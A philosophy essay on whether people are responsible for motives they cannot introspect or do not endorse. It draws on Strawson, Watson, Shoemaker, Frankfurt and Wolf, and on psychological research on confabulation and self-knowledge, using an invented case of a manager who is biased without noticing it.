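# Responsibility for motives an agent cannot see, and for agents without a unified self

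## What does it mean to hold someone responsible for a motive?

A person is morally responsible for something when others can properly praise or blame them for it. This differs from having an obligation, as when a government has "a responsibility" to help an ally, and from merely causing something, since a small child can cause a fire without deserving blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, philosophers ask whether conduct arose in the right way from powers the person has and exercised.

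Most of that discussion concerns actions, but people also praise and blame one another for their motives. A nephew's visits to his sick uncle look worse once the family learns that he was thinking of the will. Blame of this kind faces two difficulties. The person may be unable to see the motive, and there may be no single agent whose motive it is.

### Motive, intention and stated reason

A motive is a state, such as a desire or concern, that explains why an agent does something and what the behaviour is directed at. An intention is the plan the agent is carrying out, and a stated reason is the explanation the agent gives when asked. For example, a nephew intends to spend Sunday with his uncle, his motive is his desire to inherit, and his stated reason is that he happened to be in the area. Some causes of behaviour are not motives. Tiredness may explain why a teacher marks harshly at midnight,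 but being harsh doesn't serve anything the teacher wants or cares about.

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case in which a manager scores job applications from one to ten. She sincerely values fairness and has refused favours to friends because of it. Over a year, she scores applicants from one ethnic group about a point lower than others with equally good files, without noticing. Each time, she intends to find the strongest candidates. She explains each low score by something in the file, such as a gap between jobs or a stiff covering letter, and she believes her explanation. Suppose she actually gives the lower scores because she is reluctant to have people from that group on her team. That reluctance is then her motive, but she lacks reflective access to it, meaning that she cannot currently notice it in herself, report it or reason about it. The case stipulates this motive,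 whereas researchers studying implicit bias have to establish what causes such gaps in real ratings.

### Quality of will

Much recent work on responsibility starts from "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. He began with the emotions people feel towards those who treat them well or badly, such as gratitude and resentment, and called them reactive attitudes. If someone injures you by accident, you may be annoyed. If the same person does you the same injury out of contempt, you will probably resent it, though it hurts no more. Resentment responds to quality of will, which is the regard, disregard or ill will towards others that conduct expresses. Hieronymi's study of Strawson, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, ties this directly to motive and quotes Justice Holmes's remark that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and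 being kicked." The dog, Hieronymi adds, may only be working out whether to fight or run, but people care about how others regard them.

Quality of will is broader than motive. A driver who never thinks about cyclists has no motive for endangering them, but his driving shows disregard because he lacks concern for them.

Strawson's approach also explains two ways people escape blame. They are usually called excuses and exemptions, names given by Gary Watson, an American philosopher who developed the approach. An excuse, such as "I didn't see you there", shows that the conduct did not express the ill will it seemed to express. An exemption means that the demand for regard does not apply to the person at all, as with a young child. The manager might say "I didn't know I was doing it", which sounds like an ordinary excuse. But an ordinary excuse works by showing that no disregard lay behind the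 injury, and her reluctance still lay behind what she did even if she didn't know about it. If ignorance of her own motive excuses her, it must do so in some other way.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) replied to Susan Wolf, who had criticised theories on which people are responsible for whatever comes from their real or deep self, meaning the subset of their attitudes that is taken to represent them as agents. Her best-known example is JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up to torture people and is content to be that kind of man. His cruelty comes from his own values, but his upbringing left him unable to see what is wrong with them. Wolf thought that it might be unfair to hold him responsible, and that tracing conduct to a real self established only a superficial kind of responsibility.

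Watson replied that Wolf had conflated two kinds of responsibility. An agent is responsible in the attributability sense when an act or attitude shows something about her and supports moral appraisal of her. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy puts Watson's idea this way: the action expresses who someone is and where she stands on questions of value. An agent is responsible in the accountability sense when resentment, demands or sanctions are properly directed at her. Sanctions raise a question of fairness that appraisal does not. The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's notes on the article, quotes the principle Watson relied on, that sanctions are unfair to people who had no reasonable opportunity to avoid them. So one can morally criticize JoJo as cruel and still doubt that it is fair to punish or resent him.

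A good objection in the same notes is that people blame the dead, who cannot suffer from it, so blame cannot always be a sanction. If some blame carries no penalty, Watson's argument from fairness does not apply to it.

David Shoemaker, an American philosopher, added answerability, the sense in which an agent is responsible if they can properly be asked for their reasons for an act or attitude. He built a theory from all three senses in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015). In *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018), he observes that different readers of Strawson had taken "will" to mean character, judgment or regard. He keeps all three meanings and gives each its own kind of responsibility.

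Attributability concerns character, which for Shoemaker consists of a person's cares (emotional dispositions) and commitments (evaluative stance). The fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns judgments about reasons, and we test for it by asking why someone did a thing instead of not doing it. Only a person who can see the reasons against the act can answer, and the fitting emotions are regret and pride. Accountability concerns regard, which means taking other people seriously and, he argues, requires empathy. The fitting emotions are anger and gratitude. Anger in this sense includes a demand that the offender acknowledge what he did.

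A single act is enough to distinguish the three if we vary the person who does it. For example, a man mocks a housemate who is crying.

Suppose first that he is a psychopath. Disdain is a fitting response to his cruelty, so the act is attributable to him. But Shoemaker concludes that he is not accountable, because he lacks the empathy to understand what an angry housemate is demanding. It is less clear whether he is answerable. In his précis, Shoemaker says psychopaths can answer for certain evaluative judgments. Talbert (2016), in a review that shares the book's title, *Responsibility from the Margins*, finds them answerable only in an attenuated sense, because they have serious trouble seeing other people's interests as reasons.

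If he were instead an adult with a mild intellectual disability, he might be poor at weighing reasons, which would count against asking him to defend his judgment. He could still feel what he had done to his housemate, and Shoemaker thinks it fair to demand that of him.

A kind man, acting on a whim, may make a remark that gives his housemate every reason to be angry but reveals nothing about his own character. He is then accountable for a remark that is not attributable to him.

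Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the whole division. On her view, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. To be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. I am not responsible for my height, for example, because nobody can sensibly demand that I justify it. Smith uses obsessive-compulsive disorder to argue against treating attributability as a separate kind of responsibility. The disorder explains much of what a sufferer does, yet we do not call a woman a coward when fear of contamination keeps her indoors. Smith thinks this is because we do not regard her as answerable for the fear.

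Smith argues against treating accountability as a separate kind of responsibility, using two stories from Shoemaker's 2011 article on three senses of responsibility. In one, George gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has affairs and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker took the first George to be merely answerable and the second to be accountable. Smith imagines Martha finally losing her temper about the flowers. Nothing about George would have changed, so her temper cannot determine what kind of responsibility he bears.

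That is a strong reply to the article, which tied accountability to sanctions. It has less force against the 2015 book, which ties accountability to a capacity for empathy, because whether George has that capacity is a fact about him. The point about compulsion is harder to answer. According to Talbert, Shoemaker replies that merely compulsive behaviour is not attributable to a person because it does not indicate what she cares about or is committed to. Shoemaker then needs to explain which unreasoned feelings belong to the deep self. The manager's reluctance is one such feeling, and it is unclear whether it belongs.

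### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists accept at least two conditions on responsibility. One is the control condition, which requires the agent to have the right sort of control over what she does. Force or coercion would remove that control. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential version, the psychological process behind the act must be her own and must respond to reasons, but she need not have been able to do otherwise.

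The epistemic condition on moral responsibility requires an agent to know such things as what she is doing and which moral reasons bear on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* applies this condition to attitudes and traits as well as acts.

Both conditions are easiest to apply to someone who deliberates, but people often act without deliberating. Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas describe Randy, who promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the shop. He never decided to break the promise and did not know he was forgetting it, but he still seems to owe an apology. One possible explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Murray and Vargas, is that the processes that steer attention respond to reasons, so Randy had the relevant kind of control even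 though he made no conscious choice.

Similar doubts apply to the manager. She controls each score she writes down, but whether she controls the bias in her scores depends on how the process behind it works. If a colleague showed her the year's averages and the gap then closed, that would be evidence that the process responds to reasons. If the gap remained despite real effort, she would have a better claim to lack control. She knows that she is giving this applicant a six and that discrimination is wrong, but she does not know that this six is a case of discrimination.

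The standard statement of the epistemic condition does not include knowledge of one's own motive. A man may know that he is breaking a promise and that he should not, yet be mistaken about why he is doing it.

### The manager under each sense

To say that the low scores are attributable to the manager is to claim that they show she is less fair than she thinks she is. Shoemaker's account of the deep self allows this, because it includes what people care about as well as what they are committed to, and her reluctance may be one of her cares. A philosopher who built the deep self from considered values alone would have to say that the scores misrepresent her.

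Calling the manager answerable means claiming that an applicant may properly ask her why he got a six instead of a seven. She would sincerely but falsely cite the covering letter. Smith thinks the question is still proper. She considers a person with egalitarian views who finds herself treating an applicant's race as a reason not to hire. Smith holds that avowed beliefs do not settle what someone treats as a reason, and that the agent need not have reflected on her reasons, as long as she had them and can reasonably be expected to defend them. As Smith reads the 2011 article, Shoemaker also required the agent to be conscious of the judgment and endorse it. By that test the manager is not answerable. The disagreement is about whether a person can treat something as a reason without knowing that she does.

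To hold her accountable is to claim that the applicants may resent her, demand that she stop, and perhaps support a penalty. She is capable of empathy, so on Shoemaker's theory she is the kind of agent who can be an appropriate target of anger. Watson's test of fairness depends on details the case hasn't yet included. If her employer sent round the averages every quarter and she never opened the file, she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the wrong. If nobody collected the figures, it is much harder to say what she should have done differently.

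### Access to the motive and unity of the agent

The manager is one person with a motive she cannot see. In other cases the agent sees the motive, but it doesn't seem to belong to a unified self. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction, struggles against the craving and always loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that real addicts respond to incentives, and will hold off when a police officer is standing next to them. Frankfurt's invented addict is still useful here because he is divided and knows it. Dissociative identity disorder and organisations with motives of their own raise the question of unity more radically.

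| | The agent can see the motive | The agent cannot see the motive |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | A manager who knows she does not want people from a certain group on her team, and marks them down for it | The manager who marks them down without noticing |
| **A divided agent** | Frankfurt's addict, who knows that he craves the drug and that he wants to be rid of the craving | An addict just as torn, who takes the drug because he is lonely and blames his bad sleep |

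Only access changes along each row and only unity changes down each column, so neither determines the other. The unnoticing manager's failure to notice her reluctance doesn't depend on its conflict with her values, though that conflict might seem to place her in the lower row. If she had no commitment to fairness and would shrug if someone showed her the averages, nothing in her would oppose the reluctance, and she still would not have noticed it.

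The two difficulties also call for different responses. Showing the fair-minded manager her averages might be enough to reveal the motive, and she could then begin to answer for it. Telling Frankfurt's addict about his craving would not help, because he already knows about it. He needs to know whether the craving counts as his own at all, and whether he should be blamed for taking the drug even though he fought against it.

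## How well do people know their own motives?

The manager's failure to see her reluctance is an assumption of the example. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether real people are often in her position. In some experiments people seem to invent the reasons they give for their choices, while in others they report quite accurately what they were weighing. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a person can fail to know several different things about a motive.

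### Four failures of self-knowledge

| Failure | How it would look in the manager |
|---|---|
| Not noticing the motive | She has no idea that she is reluctant to have people from this group on her team. |
| Misnaming the motive | She notices that some applicants make her uneasy, and calls it a worry about whether they would enjoy the job. |
| Not knowing its cause | She knows she is reluctant, but not that the reluctance began with stories her father told. |
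| Not knowing its effect on behaviour | She knows she is reluctant and wrongly believes that she puts it aside when she scores. |

These failures can occur separately. A man may trace his fear of being left to his parents' divorce without realising that the fear is why he keeps checking his wife's phone. Similarly, a manager who wrongly thinks she has put her reluctance aside can still report and reason about it. She has reflective access to the desire but does not know that it is her motive for the low scores.

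### Nisbett and Wilson's review

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. They proposed that when someone asks us why we did something, we use beliefs we share with everyone around us to work out what would plausibly make a person do it, rather than finding the answer by looking inward. On this view, our answer is right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

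In their best-known experiment, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. The shoppers didn't know what had caused their preference, but the experiment doesn't reveal a hidden motive, since nobody wanted stockings because they were on the right.

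Another experiment in the review, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, is closer to the manager's situation. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied which of five details each reader was told: that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would soon meet the reader. Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, then estimated how much the details had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered more general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

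The experimenters calculated each detail's real effect by comparing readers who had seen it with readers who had not. For intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The observers' estimates correlated 0.98, although they had read nothing. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. The two groups gave very similar answers whether they were right or wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both were relying on common beliefs about what affects such judgments. They therefore proposed a strict test, under which a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

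The manager's explanations look weak by that standard. She says an applicant lost a point for a stiff covering letter, but a stranger might have guessed the same.

In a third experiment, people knew they had an attitude but missed its effect. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. In one version he was warm, and in the other he was cold and intolerant. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most of those who saw the cold version rated all three as irritating. They knew they disliked him but denied that this had affected their ratings. They believed instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

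The review gives less evidence about motives that people fail to notice at all. In a 1967 experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, people afraid of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed calm. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds and thought them meaningless, but they did not report being less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson count this as a change in motivation that people could not report. But they infer the change from how close people went to the snake, and people might approach a snake for reasons other than reduced fear.

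### Objections to the older experiments

Nisbett and Wilson raise some of the objections themselves. They admit that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also admit that the factor they varied may have been only one of several causes, so a person who named something else could have been right. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but they add that this gave them little advantage, because their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

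A more serious problem is that these experiments measured effects on groups. No reader in the crisis-centre study saw the file both with and without the coffee, so nobody can tell how the coffee affected any one reader's rating. If a woman correctly reported that it had put her off, the group average would not show that she was right. Each correlation also rested on just five details. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own mental processes, and complained that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly could not report.

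*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds to how later writers have used the stocking experiment. It argues that they confuse the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process, and that a person could introspect only the process. For example, a shopper might truthfully report that she looked along the row and chose the last pair, without knowing that she would have chosen any pair in that place. The objection fairly limits what the experiment shows about introspection, but it helps the manager less. An applicant who complains about a six wants to know what lowered the score, and an accurate description of what it was like to decide on the score would not tell him.

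### Choice blindness

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme was continuing its work. They had already devised a method, which they call choice blindness, that could catch individuals giving false explanations.

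Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. Each person saw 15 pairs. For three of these, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once on only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Even those who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces caught no more than 27 per cent at once. Including switches that participants claimed only afterwards to have noticed, the total across all groups was no more than 26 per cent.

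Most participants went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. This is confabulation, a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour, and these participants had no known disorder. Independent raters compared the explanations with those participants gave for faces they had chosen, and found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence.

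Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out the possibility that people saw the switch but were too polite to mention it. The same laboratory later switched samples of jam and tea on shoppers, who detected no more than a third of the switches. Other researchers have since argued that participants are less blind than the original report suggested.

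In choice blindness, people misname their motives. One man gives dark hair as the reason for a choice he made for some other reason. But the experimenter has misled him about which face he chose, so the result doesn't show that he was unaware of his reason when he pointed. Some explanations fitted the original face. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said he had chosen her because she smiled, which was true of the woman he had actually chosen. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is the norm. Their experiment shows only that people can confabulate without any outward sign of it, but that is enough reason not to assume that a confident answer is true.

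People who know their motives when they act could still sincerely misreport them later, because memory can change. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, an accomplice argued against each group's view and changed many minds. The students then recalled having held something like their new opinion all along, though they knew that the experimenters had their original answers. *I would not have done that* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 500 people in all, in which memories became distorted within minutes. Participants selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses in a game, and they reconstructed their decisions partly from what they believed they would have decided and from what they would decide now.

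### Do people interpret themselves?

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers offers a general explanation of confabulation. He argues that we learn about our own judgments and decisions with the same mental system that we use to understand other people. This system receives sensory information, which for Carruthers includes inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings as well as what we see ourselves do. It does not receive the judgments and decisions themselves. If a woman hears herself say inwardly "I'll take the train", she interprets the sentence as a decision, much as a friend would if she said it aloud. She does this so quickly and automatically that she seems to know her own mind directly.

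On this theory, the participants in the face experiment felt nothing wrong because they were explaining themselves as people always do, but from misleading evidence. Carruthers also draws on patients who had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. These patients fluently explain actions whose real cause they could not have known. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people constructing reasons for choices they had never made used the brain network involved in understanding others. This fits the theory, but these people's monitoring had already failed, and people might rely on interpretation only when that happens.

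The main alternative to Carruthers's view is that people usually have direct access to their decisions and start interpreting themselves when that access fails. Carruthers replies that interpretation alone is a simpler explanation than two methods, and that people cannot tell from the inside when they are merely interpreting. The reply has some force, but cases in which people are wrong cannot settle whether they rely on direct access or interpretation when they are right.

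In "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often wrong even about their current conscious experience, and even when they attend to it carefully. For example, if you look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, you can't tell its suit until it is close to the centre, yet many people think they see a wide scene clearly all at once. Schwitzgebel also describes his wife remarking that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He sincerely examines his feelings and finds no anger, but he concedes that she is usually right.

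If anger is making the husband bang the plates about, he has failed to notice a motive. The example assumes that his wife reads him correctly, which a sceptic could question, but most people can remember angrily denying that they were angry. Schwitzgebel's argument is a good reason not to treat someone's failure to find a motive in themselves as proof that they didn't have one.

### Evidence that people know how they choose

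*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) points out that researchers cite doubts about people's reports of their motives more often than they test them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually careful test in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies, two about homes to rent and one about films. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, shown in a table that described them by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

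The researchers checked the reports by working out from each person's choices how much weight he or she had actually given each attribute. In the standard model, a person multiplies an option's score on each attribute by the weight of that attribute, adds up the results and picks the option with the higher total. For example, someone might give size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else zero. A home that scores 1 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen gets 0.77, while one that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen gets 0.575, so she picks the larger home despite its bad kitchen. The researchers also allowed for people who used shortcuts, such as choosing by one attribute alone.

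In the two studies of homes, the weights people said they gave to different attributes correlated on average 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights they actually gave them. In the study of films, the average correlation was 0.57. About half of those choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the figures for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were worse at describing their overall method. Between 35 and 47 per cent got it entirely right, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. On average, 147 decision scientists predicted that the average correlation for homes would be 0.44.

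Morris and colleagues also ran a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed observers every choice a participant had made and paid the observers for accuracy. The participants received no such bonus, yet their correlations were higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people had information about their own choices that a well-informed stranger lacked.

This counts against the broad claim that people explaining their own motives only repeat common beliefs about why people act. It counts less against Carruthers, who agrees that we have evidence about ourselves that others lack. For example, a participant may remember thinking "not another tiny kitchen", which no observer saw. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the more plausible explanation, partly because experience of choosing homes or films did not make people more accurate, but they accept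 that they have not ruled out inference.

In a student thesis, Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge. Among 471 people choosing between foods, only 12.9 per cent named the factor that their choices indicated was most important to them. But each person made only 27 choices, over nine attributes. Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed many choices to measure accurately how much weight one person gives each attribute, and they settled on 100. Some of the apparent failures of self-knowledge in Farber's study may therefore be due to inaccurate measurement.

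Morris and colleagues tested whether people know how their preferences affect their choices, and found that they often do. The students who disliked the cold teacher did not know how their dislike affected their view of the teacher's accent. I suspect the results differ because a renter expects her wish for space to affect which home she picks, and sees each home's size in the table, whereas nobody expects to dislike an accent because the speaker is rude. The shoppers did not expect position to matter either.

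The manager is more like the students. Her reluctance may be an implicit attitude, meaning an evaluation that influences behaviour automatically and may differ from the attitude she sincerely reports, and her files don't record it. She also has something to lose by finding it, as people who deceive themselves often do. Morris and colleagues warn that in social choices people may be motivated to remain ignorant of their biases. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which few managers do through a year of applications.

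### What a theory of responsibility may assume

A theory of responsibility can reasonably assume that asking people for their reasons is worthwhile, because soon after an ordinary choice between clearly described options, most adults can say fairly accurately what mattered to them. They don't need a special inner sense to do this. Even if Carruthers is right that people learn their motives by interpreting evidence such as their own inner speech, someone who interprets it correctly has reflective access to her motive.

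The theory cannot assume that a sincere answer is correct. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and their ratings of their own insight did not predict it. A manager's certainty about why she gave a six does not make it more likely that she is right.

An account of responsibility cannot require people to know where their motives came from, because hardly anyone knows that about most of what they care about. If this ignorance excused people from blame, it would presumably also rule out praise. But people can thank a nurse for her patience even if she doesn't know how she became patient.

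People can often discover a motive's effect without introspecting any better, so ignorance of the effect should be treated separately from ignorance of the motive. The manager could score files with the names removed, or look at her averages. She has a reason to do so even if she finds no reluctance when she introspects, because she can learn from the research that people misjudge how their feelings affect their ratings. There is less evidence for motives that people do not notice at all. Such motives probably exist, but these experiments do not show how common they are, and we should not treat every mistaken explanation as a sign of one.

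## Must an agent endorse a motive on reflection for it to be the agent's own?

Frankfurt's addict knows about his craving, but he can reasonably doubt whether it is really his. On one influential view, a motive belongs to a person, in the sense that matters for responsibility, only if she reflects on it and endorses it. A motive she has never noticed would then not belong to her.

### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

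Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, uses the term "first-order desires" for desires to do or not do something, such as to have a drink or to stay at home. These desires can be unconscious, and a person can sincerely deny having one that she has. They can also conflict. Her will, in Frankfurt's sense, is the desire that actually moves her to act.

People also have desires about their desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what craving is like, so he wants to want the drug. He doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he can't. His wish to want the drug is a second-order desire. If someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, he has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. For example, a man may want to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work rather than by his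 other desires.

Frankfurt thinks that a person must have second-order volitions, and he calls a creature without them a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons. A wanton could be clever at working out how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it. Adults also act wantonly at times, when they have no second-order volition about the desire they act on.

Frankfurt compares two addicts who have the same physical addiction and cannot resist it. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. By siding with that desire, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the craving. Frankfurt thinks this is why the addict can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, although the craving is literally his. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, but he has no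 preference about which desire wins.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. But it also moves him because he wants it to, so Frankfurt concludes that he may be morally responsible for taking the drug. Frankfurt holds that people are responsible only for what they do freely, which implies that the unwilling addict is not responsible.

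This kind of endorsement need not be a moral judgment, or even a careful one. Frankfurt allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously.

### The regress objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. Suppose the unwilling addict is also a poet who likes the idea of being ruined by drugs, so that part of him wants the craving to move him to act. His second-order desires now conflict, as his first-order desires do. If only a higher desire can settle which of them is his own, he needs a third-order desire, and the same question arises about that one. He might also not care which of his second-order desires prevails, just as the wanton does not care which of his first-order desires prevails.

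Frankfurt anticipated the regress and replied that a person can stop it by identifying decisively with a desire. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work, and someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can properly say the question does not arise. Watson answered that simply refusing to consider higher-order desires beyond this point is arbitrary. If commitment is what stops the regress, then the order of the desire does not matter, because people can commit themselves to a course of action without thinking about their desires. This is a convincing criticism of the 1971 paper, though Frankfurt later developed the idea of commitment into a demand for wholeheartedness.

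### Watson's alternative

Watson distinguished between wanting something and valuing it. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. Both want to do these things but see nothing to be said for them, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh. In more ordinary cases, a person values what she wants but wants it more strongly than she thinks it deserves.

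For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make for a good and defensible life. These values and her beliefs about the facts together produce her judgments about what to do, all things considered. She acts freely to the extent that these judgments determine what she does. In compulsive behaviour, such as a kleptomaniac's stealing, the desire operates more or less independently of these judgments.

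One can still ask why an agent's values should determine which motives are her own. Watson replies that she can reject one of her values only by relying on others, and that if she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything. This reply stops the regress less arbitrarily than a decision to stop asking. But it shows only that an agent must have some values. A motive that conflicts with them might still be her own.

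Gorman's *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability* illustrates this difficulty with a murderer who treats killing as a hobby and has to choose between a killing spree and his morning workout. He decides that he most wants to go to the gym, which also fits his values and plans, but he gives in to temptation and goes out to kill. Neither his second-order volition nor his judgment about what to do supports the killing, so on both Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts it would not count as his own, which is very hard to believe. Watson acknowledged in a footnote that his distinction could not by itself separate weakness of will from compulsion.

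### Wolf's objection from JoJo

The murderer's case suggests that an act can be someone's own even if they don't fully endorse it. The case of JoJo, the dictator's son, raises the opposite worry, that a person can reflect on his motives, endorse them fully and still not be responsible.

Nobody creates their own self from nothing, so if JoJo were excused because he did not create the self that endorses his motives, everyone would be excused. Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, proposes instead that a responsible agent must be sane, which means, roughly, able to know what one is doing and whether it is right or wrong. She thinks JoJo's upbringing deprived him of this ability, and she extends the point to many slaveholders and Nazis, whom she regards as less than fully responsible.

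Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, doubted that most people share Wolf's intuition about JoJo. They gave each student one of three stories, with 30 readers for each story, and asked how blameworthy JoJo was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

| What the story told readers about JoJo | Average blame |
|---|---|
| Nothing about his childhood | 5.80 |
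| His father raised him in a country cut off from the world | 4.77 |
| The same upbringing, then a year abroad at 21, where he saw leaders treat people with respect | 4.93 |

Readers blamed JoJo less when they knew about his childhood, but they still blamed him a good deal. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected people to blame him more once he had seen an alternative, but the year abroad made no significant difference. They admit that Wolf could explain this by saying that JoJo is incapable of learning better. Their own explanation is that ignorance as deep as his might survive a year abroad even if he is able to overcome it. They also suggest that an act can be an agent's own to a greater or lesser degree.

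The survey had so few readers that it could easily have missed a small effect of the year abroad, and the average opinion of students can't establish what JoJo deserves. But the survey does challenge Wolf's argument, which, as Faraci and Shoemaker read it, depends on the assumption that people will find JoJo not responsible.

In *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, Zhang takes the case of JoJo to show that the history of the deep self matters. On Zhang's view, people are accountable only if at some point they had an unimpeded opportunity to develop and use an ability to shape who they are. This condition revives a weaker form of the demand for self-creation that Wolf wanted to avoid. Zhang denies that people must already be responsible for their earliest self-shaping, but leaves for later work a full account of how responsibility then begins.

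On Watson's later distinction, JoJo's cruelty can still be attributable to him even if his history means that he is not accountable for it. JoJo knows what his motives are but fails to see what is wrong with them, whereas the manager knows that discrimination is wrong but does not know about her reluctance.

### A motive the agent has never considered

The manager has never asked herself whether she wants this reluctance to move her, so she has neither made it more truly her own by endorsing it, as the willing addict has done with his craving, nor withdrawn from it. In Frankfurt's terms she acts wantonly when she gives the low scores, although she is a person in other respects. Frankfurt's discussion of the three addicts does not settle whether someone in her position is responsible.

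A defender of Frankfurt might reply that someone who wants only merit to influence her scores has rejected any other motive in advance. Frankfurt does mention people who want to be kind and are moved by nastiness, without forethought or resistance. But most people want to be kind, so if a general wish to be good were enough to disown every bad motive, hardly anyone's spite would be their own.

On Watson's account, the manager's reluctance lies outside her values. He describes someone whose upbringing left her averse to divorce, though she no longer sees any reason to stay married. He says she does not value staying married, even if she still feels that divorce is wicked. The manager could have picked up a similar reluctance from her father's stories. Watson also warns that a desire can temporarily colour what seem to be a person's evaluations. The manager may sincerely judge a covering letter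 stiff when she would have found nothing wrong with it if someone else had sent it.

Both accounts have trouble with a manager who gives the same low scores, has never noticed her reluctance, and wouldn't care if she found out. She hasn't endorsed the reluctance on reflection, and she need not think it contributes to a good life. If a motive needs one of these kinds of support to be the agent's own, her reluctance is no more her own than the fair-minded manager's is. Yet the two managers seem to differ in an important respect, namely how each would respond to discovering her reluctance.

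If people had to actually endorse a motive for it to be their own, many of the motives behind what they do well would also not count as theirs. A nurse who comforts a frightened patient, for example, rarely stops to consider whether she wants her sympathy to move her.

### Gorman's Minimal Approval account

Gorman keeps the idea that people can be alienated from their motives, but requires only partial endorsement, which is much less than Frankfurt or Watson require. Gorman imagines Theresa, who is at work and wants to finish an assignment, to write thank-you emails to her relatives, and to slap her boss. She isn't angry with her boss, and the urge just comes into her head from time to time. On reflection, she gives the assignment the most weight, the emails some, and the slap none. If she drifts into writing emails, that is attributable to her because she partly endorses it, but slapping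 her boss would not be. The murderer's killing spree is attributable to him because he gives some weight to his desire to kill.

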